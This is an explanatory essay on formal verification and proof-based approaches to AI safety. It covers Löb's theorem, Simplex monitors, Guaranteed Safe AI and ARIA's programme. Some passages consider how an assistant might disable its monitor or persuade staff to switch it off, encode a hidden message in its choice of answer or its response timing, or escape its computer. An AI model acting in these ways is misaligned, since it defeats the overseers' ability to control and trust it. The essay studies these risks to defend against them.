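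The calculation assumes that nobody notices and reverses a bad revision. That assumption is much too pessimistic for ordinary retraining, since people routinely reverse bad software updates. It is more reasonable for a system that could prevent people from reversing the change.

Proof is attractive for systems that change themselves because its errors need not accumulate. In the 2005 message that MIRI quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct unaided within the age of the universe, but that a computer could check the complete proof if people chose the intermediate results. He accepted that such a proof isn't certain, because the logic might be inconsistent. But he argued that if the logic is consistent, a longer proof is no less reliable, because its steps are not independent sources of failure. If there is a 1% chance that the logic is inconsistent,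 that chance is still 1% at the thousandth revision.

Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could find proofs about its own revisions at least as efficiently as a human mathematician. That looks much more plausible now that language models have written proofs millions of lines long. But his comparison is about the logic, and a system also has to run its proofs through a checker. Each new proof could trigger a bug in the checker, like those in Lean's kernel, so some risk does grow with the number of revisions.

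An error in the specification is more serious, because it survives every revision. Suppose the pump's specification still has the mistake about clock hours, but the original program waits 15 minutes between doses to let the motor cool. No 60-minute period can then contain more than five doses, so the mistake does no harm. A later revision controls the motor better and drops the wait. It comes with a valid proof that the pump delivers at most 10 units in any clock hour, but a patient can now receive 20 units within minutes. The wait had made the first version safe, but nobody had written that down, so nothing required later versions to keep it. A system very good at finding improvements will probably discover many such changes.

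### Löb's theorem and the approval of successors

Even with a perfect specification, an agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, faces a logical difficulty if it acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

Let T be the logical system in which the agent writes its proofs. Löb's theorem states that T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P" only for statements P that T can already prove, even though it seems natural to accept this principle for every P. *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, by Bailitis, Kirst and Forster, gives the exact result for a standard theory of arithmetic. The same holds for any stronger system of the usual kind.

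The proof assumes that T proves "if P is provable, then P". It uses a sentence L, constructed by a standard method in logic, that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

1. If L is provable, then so is the equivalent statement "if L is provable, then P".
2. If L is provable, T can also prove that it is, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. Combining this with the previous step gives a proof of P.
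3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
4. Since T also proves "if P is provable, then P", it proves "if L is provable, then P".
5. But that statement is equivalent to L. So L is provable, T can confirm this, and P follows.

Now let P be "0 = 1". If T could prove that its proofs of P would be correct, it could prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true. It cannot even prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

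Suppose an agent runs a hospital's drug pumps and wants to hand over to a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule and uses the same logic, T. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares about this situation. They start from what they call the Vingean principle, that an agent able to predict in detail what its successor would do would already be as intelligent as the successor. The agent therefore has to argue in general terms that the successor will act only if it has proved in T that the action is safe, that whatever T proves is true, and that everything the successor does will therefore be safe. Löb's theorem prevents the agent from establishing in T that whatever T proves is true. The agent could avoid that step by proving for itself that each of the successor's actions is safe, but then it would have to know those actions in advance.

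The agent cannot approve the successor by this argument, even if the successor is safe. The same problem affects an agent that never changes. *Vingean Reflection*, an account of open problems from a MIRI workshop, describes an agent that runs out of memory and writes a theorem it has proved in a notebook. A week later, it can work out from the notebook that it must have proved the theorem, but it cannot conclude that the theorem is true.

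The obstacle arises only when a successor's safety depends on proofs that the successor will find later. If the agent writes a new pump program with three fixed rules, it can prove directly, as the engineers did, that the program never exceeds the limit.

### Ways round the obstacle

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker logic than its own. For instance, the agent could reason in a formal theory T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, while the successor reasons in T alone. But the successor would also need a stronger logic than its own successor, so with ten such assumptions the chain would stop after ten generations.

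Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found constructions that let the chain continue forever without the logic falling below a chosen strength. However, one of them, Marcello's Waterfall, can let agents put off a goal forever, a problem called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's goal is to repair a boiler. It can prove that its successor will get the boiler repaired, so it doesn't do the job today. Each successor reasons the same way, and none of them ever repairs it. *A simple model of the loebstacle* describes the general dilemma that the strongest ways of restoring trust lead to contradictions, while weaker ones can lead to endless delay.

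Another construction, model polymorphism, avoids both problems by trusting future copies with only some of the agent's goals. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a version of it in the HOL4 theorem prover. An agent built this way still cannot use a decision that an identical copy has just made, even if it can prove that the copy takes only safe actions. The Waterfall agents do worse on another test in the workshop's list. Many agents with strict safety requirements would destroy themselves because they cannot prove that they will remain safe. The Waterfall agents avoid this, but only by rewriting themselves every time they examine their own code.

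Some researchers propose keeping part of the system fixed. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver suggested that the second agent should be able to think but not act, which in a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. A comment on *seeking collaborators* proposes a learning algorithm whose top level stays fixed while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. Amin (2026) describes programs that extend themselves only when a fixed kernel accepts a proof about the extension. A related demonstration in Lean, *climber*, applies this to the logic itself. A language model would propose new axioms, each with a certificate of soundness, and Lean would accept or reject the certificate from outside the growing system. The system's logic can then get stronger under supervision, but Lean cannot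 certify its own logic, so people still need other reasons to trust it.

Another option is to require less than proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes a logic for agents that have strong evidence for their beliefs and do not always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem does not follow in this logic. Stuart Armstrong observed that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning either, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from this observation and derives some preliminary theorems. In that paper, one version of an agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other.

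Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations in advance, which no real agent can do. For example, a robot of this kind might be able to rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it behaves differently tomorrow. It could instead pretend to use the iron, and tomorrow behave as though it had. If the results depend only on its outward behaviour, pretending works just as well, so the robot has no reason to prefer real rewiring.

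An agent that makes one decision at a time can settle for a worse outcome than it could have achieved. Suppose it has to choose a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it will choose red now, although it would do better to rewrite itself to always choose green. The theorem for such agents has to assume that they never face this kind of problem. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and say that their theorems are far from being usable as practical advice.

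Giving up proof also lets errors accumulate, which is the problem that made proof attractive. If an agent approves each successor on evidence that is wrong 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting through 100 approvals without an error is again 37%. But a theorem that an agent will preserve its properties applies to bad properties too, so an agent that had accepted the clock-hour rule would pass it on to its successors.

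### How much the obstacle matters

People disagree about whether any of this will affect real systems. *New report* says that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares used proofs because they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning, and they hoped the results would carry over to more realistic methods. *escaping the loebian obstacle* argues that the problem comes from reading Löb's theorem as a ban on trusting one's own reasoning. People reason in ways that a logician could formalise, and they manage without a proof that all their reasoning is sound.

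Bill Hibbard raised a more practical objection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). An agent that proves things about the world must first assume probabilities for different environments. Because those assumptions are arbitrary, he argued, its proofs about the world are no more reliable than another agent's statistical calculations. A proof can't make an assumed probability more accurate, but Yudkowsky's argument was about errors that enter at each revision, and a proof can still remove some of those.

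Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI in 2016 despite strong reservations. It was not convinced that MIRI's approach was more valuable than others, and it had trouble judging the technical quality of the work. In a discussion on Open Philanthropy's website, MIRI's side concedes that practical advanced AI will almost certainly not be based on logic, but defends the research as a way to understand how a system could reason reliably. MIRI's side doubts that people could make AI safe without that understanding.

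The language models of 2026 act without requiring a proof first, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't stop them from helping to build their successors. It is an objection to one plan for making that process safe, in which the AI itself approves each new version by proof. If people or a fixed checker approve the new versions instead, the system doesn't have to prove that its own logic is sound, though the approvers still need something precise to check.

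### The Simplex architecture

MIRI did not expect anyone to verify a complete AGI. In a note to its post on proofs, MIRI suggested that early AGIs might have several layers, and that developers might design only the top one, which controls the others, so that they could prove things about it. In a hospital, for example, the top layer might be a short program that sends a drug order only after a doctor has approved it, while learned parts below it read the patient's notes and draft the order. Engineers could prove that no order goes out without approval, however often the learned parts changed. But if a learned part left an allergy out of its summary, the doctor might approve a fatal order without the system breaking the rule.

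In reply to Frith, Fisher proposed verifying only the monitor, the switch and the basic system, and leaving the learned part unverified. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. F3269-17, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, endorses this kind of design.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. Ordinary navigation equipment can locate it, and an ordinary guidance system can take over if it strays. To see what the engineers would have to prove, suppose the aircraft flies at up to 20 metres a second and can slow down by 4 metres a second every second, so it needs at most 50 metres to stop. The monitor reads its position every half second, with an error of up to 5 metres, and switching to the ordinary guidance system takes another half second.

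| What happens | Greatest distance |
|---|---|
| The drone flies on until the next reading | 10 m |
| The basic system takes over | 10 m |
| The drone brakes to a halt | 50 m |
| Error in the measured position | 5 m |
| Total | 75 m |

If the monitor switches as soon as it measures 75 metres or less to the boundary, the drone never crosses it. The proof does not depend on the network that normally flies the drone, so it remains valid even if the developers retrain the network every night or let it learn in the air.

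The proof still depends on the figures in the table. If a tailwind carries the drone at 25 metres a second, the total rises to 108 metres, and the drone could stop 33 metres outside the boundary. The basic system also needs somewhere to land before the battery runs out. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that monitors and fallbacks add complexity and can cause failures of their own.

A self-driving car is harder to handle this way because its monitor has to detect moving people and vehicles, usually with another learned system. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle in Arizona. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, so it never correctly predicted her path. A perfectly verified monitor that relied on the same information would also have lacked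 a correct prediction of her path.

A safe fallback is also harder to design for a car than for a drone, which can hover. A car that stops in the road may block an ambulance, and San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a car several basic systems for different conditions, such as radar and emergency braking in heavy traffic, and longer-range cameras and speed control on a highway. Engineers would then also have to verify the part that decides which conditions the car is in. Sometimes it is better to change the job, for example by running a shuttle bus on its own track, where it doesn't need a neural network to recognise pedestrians.

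### Limits and fallbacks for a general-purpose assistant

Now suppose the hospital gives a language model access to its email, patient records and appointment system, and asks it to help with whatever the staff need. A monitor could easily enforce limits such as "no more than 100 emails an hour" or "no payment above £500". These would stop some accidents, but a single email giving the wrong dose can kill a patient without breaking either limit. The monitor can't enforce a limit on harm itself, because no instrument measures how close an email is to causing it.

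The monitor also has to act in time. The drone's engineers know that it can't travel more than 70 metres before it stops, so they know how early the monitor must switch to the fallback. If the assistant gives a patient bad advice, the harm may appear weeks later, after the patient has followed the advice and it is too late for a fallback to take over.

Stopping the assistant often works as a fallback when it is giving a single answer, because it can decline to reply, but stopping it in the middle of a task may not be safe. If the assistant has cancelled 300 appointments in order to rearrange them, switching it off leaves 300 patients without appointments. A basic program could restore the old appointments from a copy, but it could not finish a half-written referral letter. A member of staff could take over instead, but they would need time to find out what the assistant had been doing, and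 one person could not keep up if the assistant did the work of twenty.

These problems are smaller when the job is narrow. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that ordinary software can often check a schedule or a design, however an AI produced it. If the assistant only drew up the nurses' rota, a monitor could confirm that nobody worked two shifts in a row, and use last week's rota if the new one failed the check. For a general system, developers would need a suitable limit and a safe fallback for every job people might give it.

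The Simplex architecture also assumes that the monitor stays in place. The drone's network cannot alter the monitor, but an assistant that maintains the hospital's software might be able to. Demski and colleagues want to know when an AI system would have no motive to remove its safeguards, whether by changing its own code or by manipulating people. Engineers can run the monitor on a separate computer that the assistant cannot reach, but this won't stop the assistant from persuading someone to switch the monitor off.

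## Proofs about an AI system's effects on the world

A proof about a neural network alone relates its inputs to its outputs. Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals for proofs that also cover the consequences of those outputs. For example, if a hospital's AI assistant sends an email with the wrong dose, the harm happens after the email is sent. To prove that the assistant's emails never hurt anyone, engineers would need a mathematical description of what happens next, including who reads the email, what they do and how the drug affects the patient.

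### The definition

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce the guarantee:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which works out how well the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

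The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification, and any simplifications should overstate the danger where possible.

The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. Advocates call this arrangement a gatekeeper. People have to understand the world model instead, which may be easier. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

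In the formal version, a policy π chooses the system's next action from what it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification ψ gives each policy and world model a score, ψ(π, m), between 0 and 1. The score could be the probability that no patient receives an overdose. The verifier calculates or estimates the score, often as a range. If people require a score of at least 0.999, a range from 0.9995 to 1 is good enough, but a range from 0.99 to 1 isn't. Even if the true score is 1, the verifier hasn't ruled out a score below 0.999.

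The world model returns a set of distributions because probabilities don't capture some kinds of uncertainty. For example, nobody has good grounds for saying that a stranger who receives an email has a 3% chance of misusing it. This is called Knightian uncertainty, and it differs from the uncertainty of a die roll, where everyone agrees on the chances. The model can list what the stranger might do without giving any probabilities, and the verifier then has to check every possibility on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people this way, because a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would itself be an AGI.

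### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order synthetic DNA with any sequence they choose. Most orders are for medicine or research, but someone could order part of a dangerous virus. One of the paper's example problems involves an AI system that screens DNA orders.

The specification has two parts. The system must reject sequences that people could use to make pathogens, poisons or other harmful substances, and accept sequences with useful applications. Without the second part, a system could meet the specification by rejecting every order. To make the first part exact, someone has to set a maximum acceptable risk, such as a one in a million chance that an accepted order contributes to serious harm.

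"Harm" also needs a definition. The paper sketches one in which an action causes harm if it leads to a worse outcome than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that relieves half of his pain, when another drug would have relieved all of it. She has harmed him if the default is normal care, but not if the default is no treatment. People would therefore have to choose a default for every kind of situation, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that building this into a realistic world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

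The world model has to connect each sequence with the molecules it can produce, and those molecules with disease. A complete model would also need to cover what the customer might do with the order.

In this example, the paper has the AI system check the risk itself and describes no separate verifier, but the definition implies what one would have to do. Suppose the world model gives a sequence at most a one in a thousand chance of working as part of a dangerous virus. The model doesn't include a probability that the customer is malicious, so the verifier must assume that he is. The risk could then be one in a thousand, which is a thousand times too high, so the verifier rejects the order. If the figure for another sequence is one in ten million, the verifier can accept the order, whoever placed it. The drawback is that the first customer may well have been an honest cancer researcher.

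The result need not be a proven bound. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 10 | A proven bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |
| 9 | A proven upper bound on the risk according to the world model, which may be zero |
| 8 | An estimate, with a formula for how much the verifier has not yet covered |
| 6–7 | An estimate that would become correct if the computer ran for ever |
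| 1–5 | Test results, from improvised tests to automated searches for failures |
| 0 | No quantitative result |

They say strong guarantees require level 8 or above. But their definition also allows guarantees that hold only in the limit, so a system could meet it with an estimate whose error nobody knows at any given time.

World models are also rated from 0 to 5. At level 1, the model is a black-box simulator learned from data. At level 3, experts have checked every part of the model, though an AI may have helped to write it. At level 4, someone has proved that the model is a faithful simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Engineers can mix levels, for instance by modelling a system's sensors at a higher level than its users.

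### Programs and machines that demand proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed the strictest version of the idea a year earlier, in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that dangerous machines should refuse to take any action without a proof that it is allowed.

Tegmark and Omohundro's design relies on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in his 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification, and a computer can check the proof before running the program. The design extends this to hardware. A graphics processor would run only programs with valid proofs, a DNA machine would build only permitted sequences, and a drone would not take off without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro call the rules inside each machine a provable contract. Meta-contracts would govern how people could change these contracts, for example by a vote.

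Suppose terrorists want to use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. The design program, the processors it runs on, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof, and the terrorists would have to get past all of these requirements.

Dalrymple and colleagues would let a neural network propose actions and would check the results, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems in use will generally not be neural networks. AI would discover how to do a task and then rewrite this knowledge as an ordinary program with a proof. People would keep control of the specification and the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks succeed because they learn well, and that after training, an ordinary program could do the same work as efficiently. But for some tasks, like the lift camera's, such a program may not exist.

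*Provably safe systems* also explains why AI might find the proofs quickly. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. If there are two choices for each symbol, there are 2^40 candidate proofs of 40 symbols, about a trillion. If the problem splits into two separate proofs of 20 symbols, there are only 2^20 + 2^20 candidates, about two million. Programmers already divide large programs into parts and have an informal reason why each part works, which suggests where to split the proof.

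The hardware is harder to protect. An attacker with enough force can destroy any machine, so the aim is to stop him from using it. A machine that detects tampering could erase its secret keys, without which it is useless to him. But then anyone who can set off the detector can disable the machine. Attackers may also tamper with the hardware before the machine is in use. Researchers have described a chip with a hidden capacitor that charges when a program uses a rare instruction and eventually opens a back door. A proof about the chip's official design would not cover the capacitor. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that machines will detect every physically possible attack, and they list this among the unsolved problems.

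Proofs about an AI system's effects on the world would begin with useful specifications that are much easier to write than "don't harm humans", such as "nobody can log in without valid credentials". Others could require a program to have an expiry date, or a processor to stop unless a regulator keeps sending it digital tokens. Even these need care, because a system can satisfy a specification and still be unsafe. For 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A verified lock with that code would have satisfied the specification "nobody can launch without the code".

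### Modelling a virus

In 2024, Andrew Dickson criticised both papers in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, replied to him and others in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson's first objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Any model of biology or society will be a severe simplification, so a proof about the model establishes little about the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars with formally verified software. The proof showed that the program was free of certain internal faults, but it did not cover a short circuit or a defective transistor, let alone the landing. He thinks that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body in molecular detail.

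Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but says the model only has to be sound, meaning that every claim in it is true. A sound model can be vague. It must allow for everything that will happen, but it can allow for other outcomes too. For example, the claim that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees is true whether the temperature is 20 or 49, and that claim may be all a safety proof needs.

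She applies this to viruses. To infect someone, a virus has to enter a cell, which requires one of its proteins to interact with a protein on the cell's surface. A computer could check each possible pair, modelling only a tiny patch of the surface. If a virus had 30 proteins and the cells had 3,000 surface proteins between them, the computer would have 90,000 pairs to check. Checking them would be far less work than simulating a body. If no pair let the virus in, it could not infect anyone. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

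This makes the problem much smaller, but the program must still err on the safe side for every pair. If it misses 1% of the interactions that let a virus in, a terrorist can try different designs until one gets through. A proof can't show that the program misses none, because only experiments can show how real proteins behave. The method also would not cover poisons, which the paper's specification includes. Ammann accepts that the wider system of defences she envisages, which includes a stock of antibodies against each threat, is too hard to build at present.

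Steve Omohundro gave a different answer in a comment on Ammann's post. He said that he and Tegmark were proposing that a biosafety board, not a computer, decide which DNA is safe for humans. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make no others.

This is much more feasible, because the proof only has to show that the machine compares each order with the list and that nobody can bypass the comparison. Dickson's objection to modelling the human body no longer applies, because nobody is trying to model it. But this is also a smaller proposal than the ones in the papers. The 2023 paper describes a design program that produces only designs provably safe for humans, and the 2024 paper, which Omohundro also co-wrote, describes an AI that judges the risk of each sequence. With a list, the board has to understand the biology, and a researcher with a new sequence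 has to wait for the board's decision.

### Measuring the starting conditions

Dickson also argued that even a perfect model needs detailed data about the world's initial state, and that people usually can't collect it. Ammann replied that this matters only for exact predictions. If the model allows for a range of starting conditions, a proof can cover all of them.

The drug pump shows the limits of this reply. As before, the amount in the patient's body approaches the hourly dose divided by the fraction removed each hour. Suppose the dose is 10 units, and the doctors know only that the fraction is between a tenth and a half. They can prove, without measuring anything, that the amount never exceeds 100 units. But if 30 units is dangerous, that proof doesn't show that the dose is safe. They could reduce the dose to 3 units, which keeps every patient below 30. But a patient with healthy kidneys,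 who removes half the drug each hour, would then never have more than 6 units in his body and might be in severe pain.

So a guarantee is still possible when data is missing, but it can be too weak to use or too restrictive to follow. Here the doctors can easily get the missing data by testing the patient's kidneys, but there may be no comparable test for a national economy or a new virus.

One commenter on Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper began and had turned down an offer of co-authorship, thought this problem was fatal. A model that allows any outcome is sound but worthless, and the commenter found it "risible" to claim that anyone could build sound models without this flaw. The commenter also called Guaranteed Safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and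 several projects had funding.

### What "guarantee" means

Dickson said he would find the proposals much more reasonable if their advocates promised only rough estimates of failure rates. He thought they were promising proofs that complex AI systems in the physical world would never fail.

Ammann calls this a false choice. A verifier can prove that something never happens, that its probability is at most 1%, or that an estimate will get closer to the truth the longer the computer runs. She says that Guaranteed Safe AI does not promise "100% safety".

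The 2024 definition supports her. The 2023 paper is closer to Dickson's description, since Tegmark and Omohundro write that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". This is true, but something proved impossible in a model may still be possible in the world.

Much of this disagreement is about wording. Dickson and Ammann both accept that a proof covers a model, which may be wrong. The phrase "a proven bound, if this model is right" would suit both. A researcher working on Guaranteed Safe AI said in the same discussion that the name is a misnomer if the method is only one of several layers of protection.

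A proof can mislead people about the size of a risk. Suppose a verifier proves that, according to a model of the world, the chance of a disaster is at most one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The proof gives no protection if the model is wrong, so people can be sure only that the risk is below about one in a thousand. Improving the model would lower that bound much more than further work on the proof.

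The chance that the model fails also grows over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With a one in a million chance of error each minute, that minimum is 99.9% for a day but 59% for a year.

Dickson expected guarantees about the physical world to last only briefly. Ammann thinks short-lived guarantees are enough if the system has to renew them. The verifier may only need to show that a simpler backup system could still take over safely a few moments later, as with the drone's monitor. This works if the system can stop safely when a renewal fails.

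Other disagreements would remain whatever people called the result. One is whether anyone can build a sound and useful model of infection. That depends on biology and computing, and only a working example is likely to settle it.

### Which AI systems it would cover

Ammann concedes that the approach is unsuitable where the result depends on what particular people do. She also does not think it can make chatbots safe, because conversation is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. It suits subjects that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

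The commenter who asked for a demonstration complained that advocates describe narrow, well-understood problems when discussing whether the method is feasible, but very powerful AI when discussing why it matters. Another participant wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work the method could cover, but nobody in the discussion gave one.

Ammann replies that people could use a powerful, untrusted AI for many narrow jobs without letting it do anything else. Such an AI might be good enough at psychology to be dangerous to talk to, so she wants to limit how much it can communicate. If a proof shows that an answer is correct and that no other answer is, the AI can only give that answer or refuse, so its choice carries at most one bit of information.

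Suppose the hospital asks for a nurses' rota and 1,024 rotas meet all the rules. The AI could use its choice among them to send a hidden ten-bit message. The hospital could prevent this by adding rules until only one rota is left, for example by asking for the cheapest and breaking ties alphabetically. One commenter pointed out that the AI might still signal through how long it took to answer. The method also rules out the requests people most want a general AI for, such as a well-written report, because these have no single correct answer.

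### Matching the proof to the machine

Anyone can rerun a proof checker, so advocates hope that companies and countries that don't trust each other could use proofs as evidence. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that a machine matches the one described in the proof. Someone may have changed a circuit or added a back door, and checking would mean taking the machine apart.

Ammann suggests combining the proof with a cryptographic signature that identifies the system, and with hardware that resists tampering. This is a reasonable answer for software, since a computer can confirm that two programs are identical. For a physical machine, the buyer has to trust whoever made the tamper-resistant part instead of the seller. The buyer may still be better off, because one small part is easier to inspect than a whole machine.

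### How much AI can help

Dickson accepted that AI would get better at finding proofs. He argued that the world model and the specification are the harder part, and that if only superintelligent AI can write them, it will arrive too late to help. Ammann expected much weaker AI to be useful, since it could draft parts of a model, suggest corrections and look for surprising cases that a specification allows, while people checked the result.

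AI has since become much better at writing proofs, as Claude's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem shows, but both sides had expected progress in this area. That proof is about mathematics, so it provides little evidence that AI can write a sound model of a hospital.

### ARIA's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, whose web page gives a budget of £59 million. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. Kathleen Fisher, who ran DARPA's work on verified drones, now heads ARIA.

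The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, then use this success to persuade people that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper. One group of teams would build the tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A second would train AI systems to use these tools, and a third would apply the tools to physical systems.

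In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had cancelled the second part, on machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every leading model of the previous year was more capable than he had expected. He now thought general AI systems would soon acquire most of the necessary skills, so there was much less reason to pay a special team to develop them. When he said he would probably select none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. The £18 million for this work went to the tools instead.

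ARIA later also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI to the public than general-purpose chat. The plan assumed that companies might hold back AI with dangerous uses, which ARIA says events have proved false.

Ammann, who had by then replaced Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026 in the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by giving large numbers of AI agents open-source tools for producing verified software and designs. It will focus first on cybersecurity and finish at the end of 2027.

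One likely demonstration is a verified firewall, a program that controls which messages can reach a computer. Some connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to run over dedicated wires but now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. Dalrymple proposed the firewall to protect these connections.

The thesis's larger, long-term goal is a common mathematical language in which people and AI agents can describe anything from a computer chip to an epidemic, including things to which nobody can assign a probability. A specification could then limit how much the AI's actions raise the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing.

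It also describes a way to prove things about physical systems that neural networks control. Suppose a controller closes at least a tenth of the gap between a room's temperature and 20 degrees every minute. The gap then keeps shrinking, so the temperature can't drift away from 20 degrees. Mathematicians call a quantity like this gap a Lyapunov function. A power grid's Lyapunov function may be far too complicated for people to find, but an AI could search for one, and a small checker would only need to confirm that it always shrinks. The proof would still depend on the model of the physical system. If the model of the room leaves out the windows, the proof won't hold for the real room when someone opens one in winter.

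Dickson's question about matching a proof to a machine is still listed as an open problem. Ammann writes that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them.

### What the move to software shows

ARIA said it changed direction because AI was advancing faster than expected, cyberattacks were an urgent threat, and results come sooner in software. It did not cite a failure of world models. Its reasons are good ones, and Ammann had named cybersecurity as one of the most promising uses in an earlier reply to critics.

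Cybersecurity is also where Dickson's objections are weakest. Another example problem in the 2024 paper is to translate a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave the same as the old one and to be free of certain security faults. The world model consists of the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do, so there is no need to model a cell or predict how a patient will react to an email. The cancelled round of funding would have paid for harder tests, in which a wrong model of the physical world could make a valid proof useless.

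The people running ARIA's programme found that AI was learning to write programs and proofs sooner than they had planned for, so the verifier looks more feasible than it did in 2024. There is much less new evidence about world models and specifications of harm, and ARIA's decision to start with software has postponed the experiment that would have provided the most.

Verified software would still be valuable for AI safety because it could make it harder for thieves to steal a powerful model, or for a model to escape the computer that contains it. But even a verified firewall checks messages against rules about who may send what to whom, so it would let through an email specifying a fatal dose if the hospital's assistant had permission to send email.

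The results so far follow the same pattern. The best still come from Fisher's DARPA programme, whose verified components also withstood long attacks on a crewed helicopter, but those proofs were about software. Ammann also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation, which beats most people. Its designers modelled the soft rubber of the bat as three extra springs. The robot shows that a simple model can be good enough for a difficult physical task, but nobody proved how far the springs' behaviour could differ from that of real rubber.

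Within ARIA's programme, a team from the company HASH has worked on supply chains for medicines. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how supplies move and identified the most promising uses. It is now building and testing systems with industrial partners. ARIA's description includes no measured results, such as fewer late deliveries or a proven limit on shortages.

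In 2026, ARIA also invited teams to apply for funding to verify the most ambitious security-critical systems they could, and offered separate funding for teams that would try to break such systems. If the attackers publish their findings, people will be able to compare the proofs with the results of the attacks. Nobody can yet make that kind of comparison for a proof about a virus or a hospital.

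## Whether these properties should be required

Even if engineers learn to prove that an AI system won't hurt anyone in a hospital, governments still have to decide whether to demand such proofs. The case for demanding them has five steps:

1. The failure of an advanced AI system could be catastrophic and irreversible.
2. Whoever builds such a system should therefore show beforehand that it is safe.
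3. Testing alone can't show this.
4. Proof, transparency and human assessability together can.
5. Developers can achieve all three in time and at a bearable cost.

Advocates conclude that governments should require all three properties, but to support this they need to show that nothing less would be enough. Even if testing alone is too weak and the three properties together would be enough, a combination of tests, inspection, monitoring and a few proofs might also provide strong enough evidence about an AI system.

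The argument supports requiring human assessability more strongly than requiring proof or transparency. A developer who has to show that a system is safe can't do so unless somebody can judge the evidence. Proof and transparency are only two ways of producing that evidence. The Space Shuttle's programmers managed without formal verification, and an inspector can judge the lift's door lock without understanding the camera's network.

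### The burden of proof

*Provably safe systems* compares AI with medicines, as Fox did. Drug companies pay for clinical trials because they can't get a new drug approved without them, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect a similar rule for AI to make developers invest heavily in safety research. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues more mildly that developers of the most capable systems should be able to explain why they think the risk is acceptable.

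Whether the burden is worth imposing depends on how much harm a system could do. Suppose that collecting the evidence delays a system by a year, and that the system would have saved 10,000 lives in that year. If its failure could kill all 8 billion people, requiring the evidence saves more lives on average than the delay loses, as long as it lowers the chance of that failure by more than one in 800,000. If the worst possible failure would kill 100 people, the delay would lose more lives than the evidence could save.

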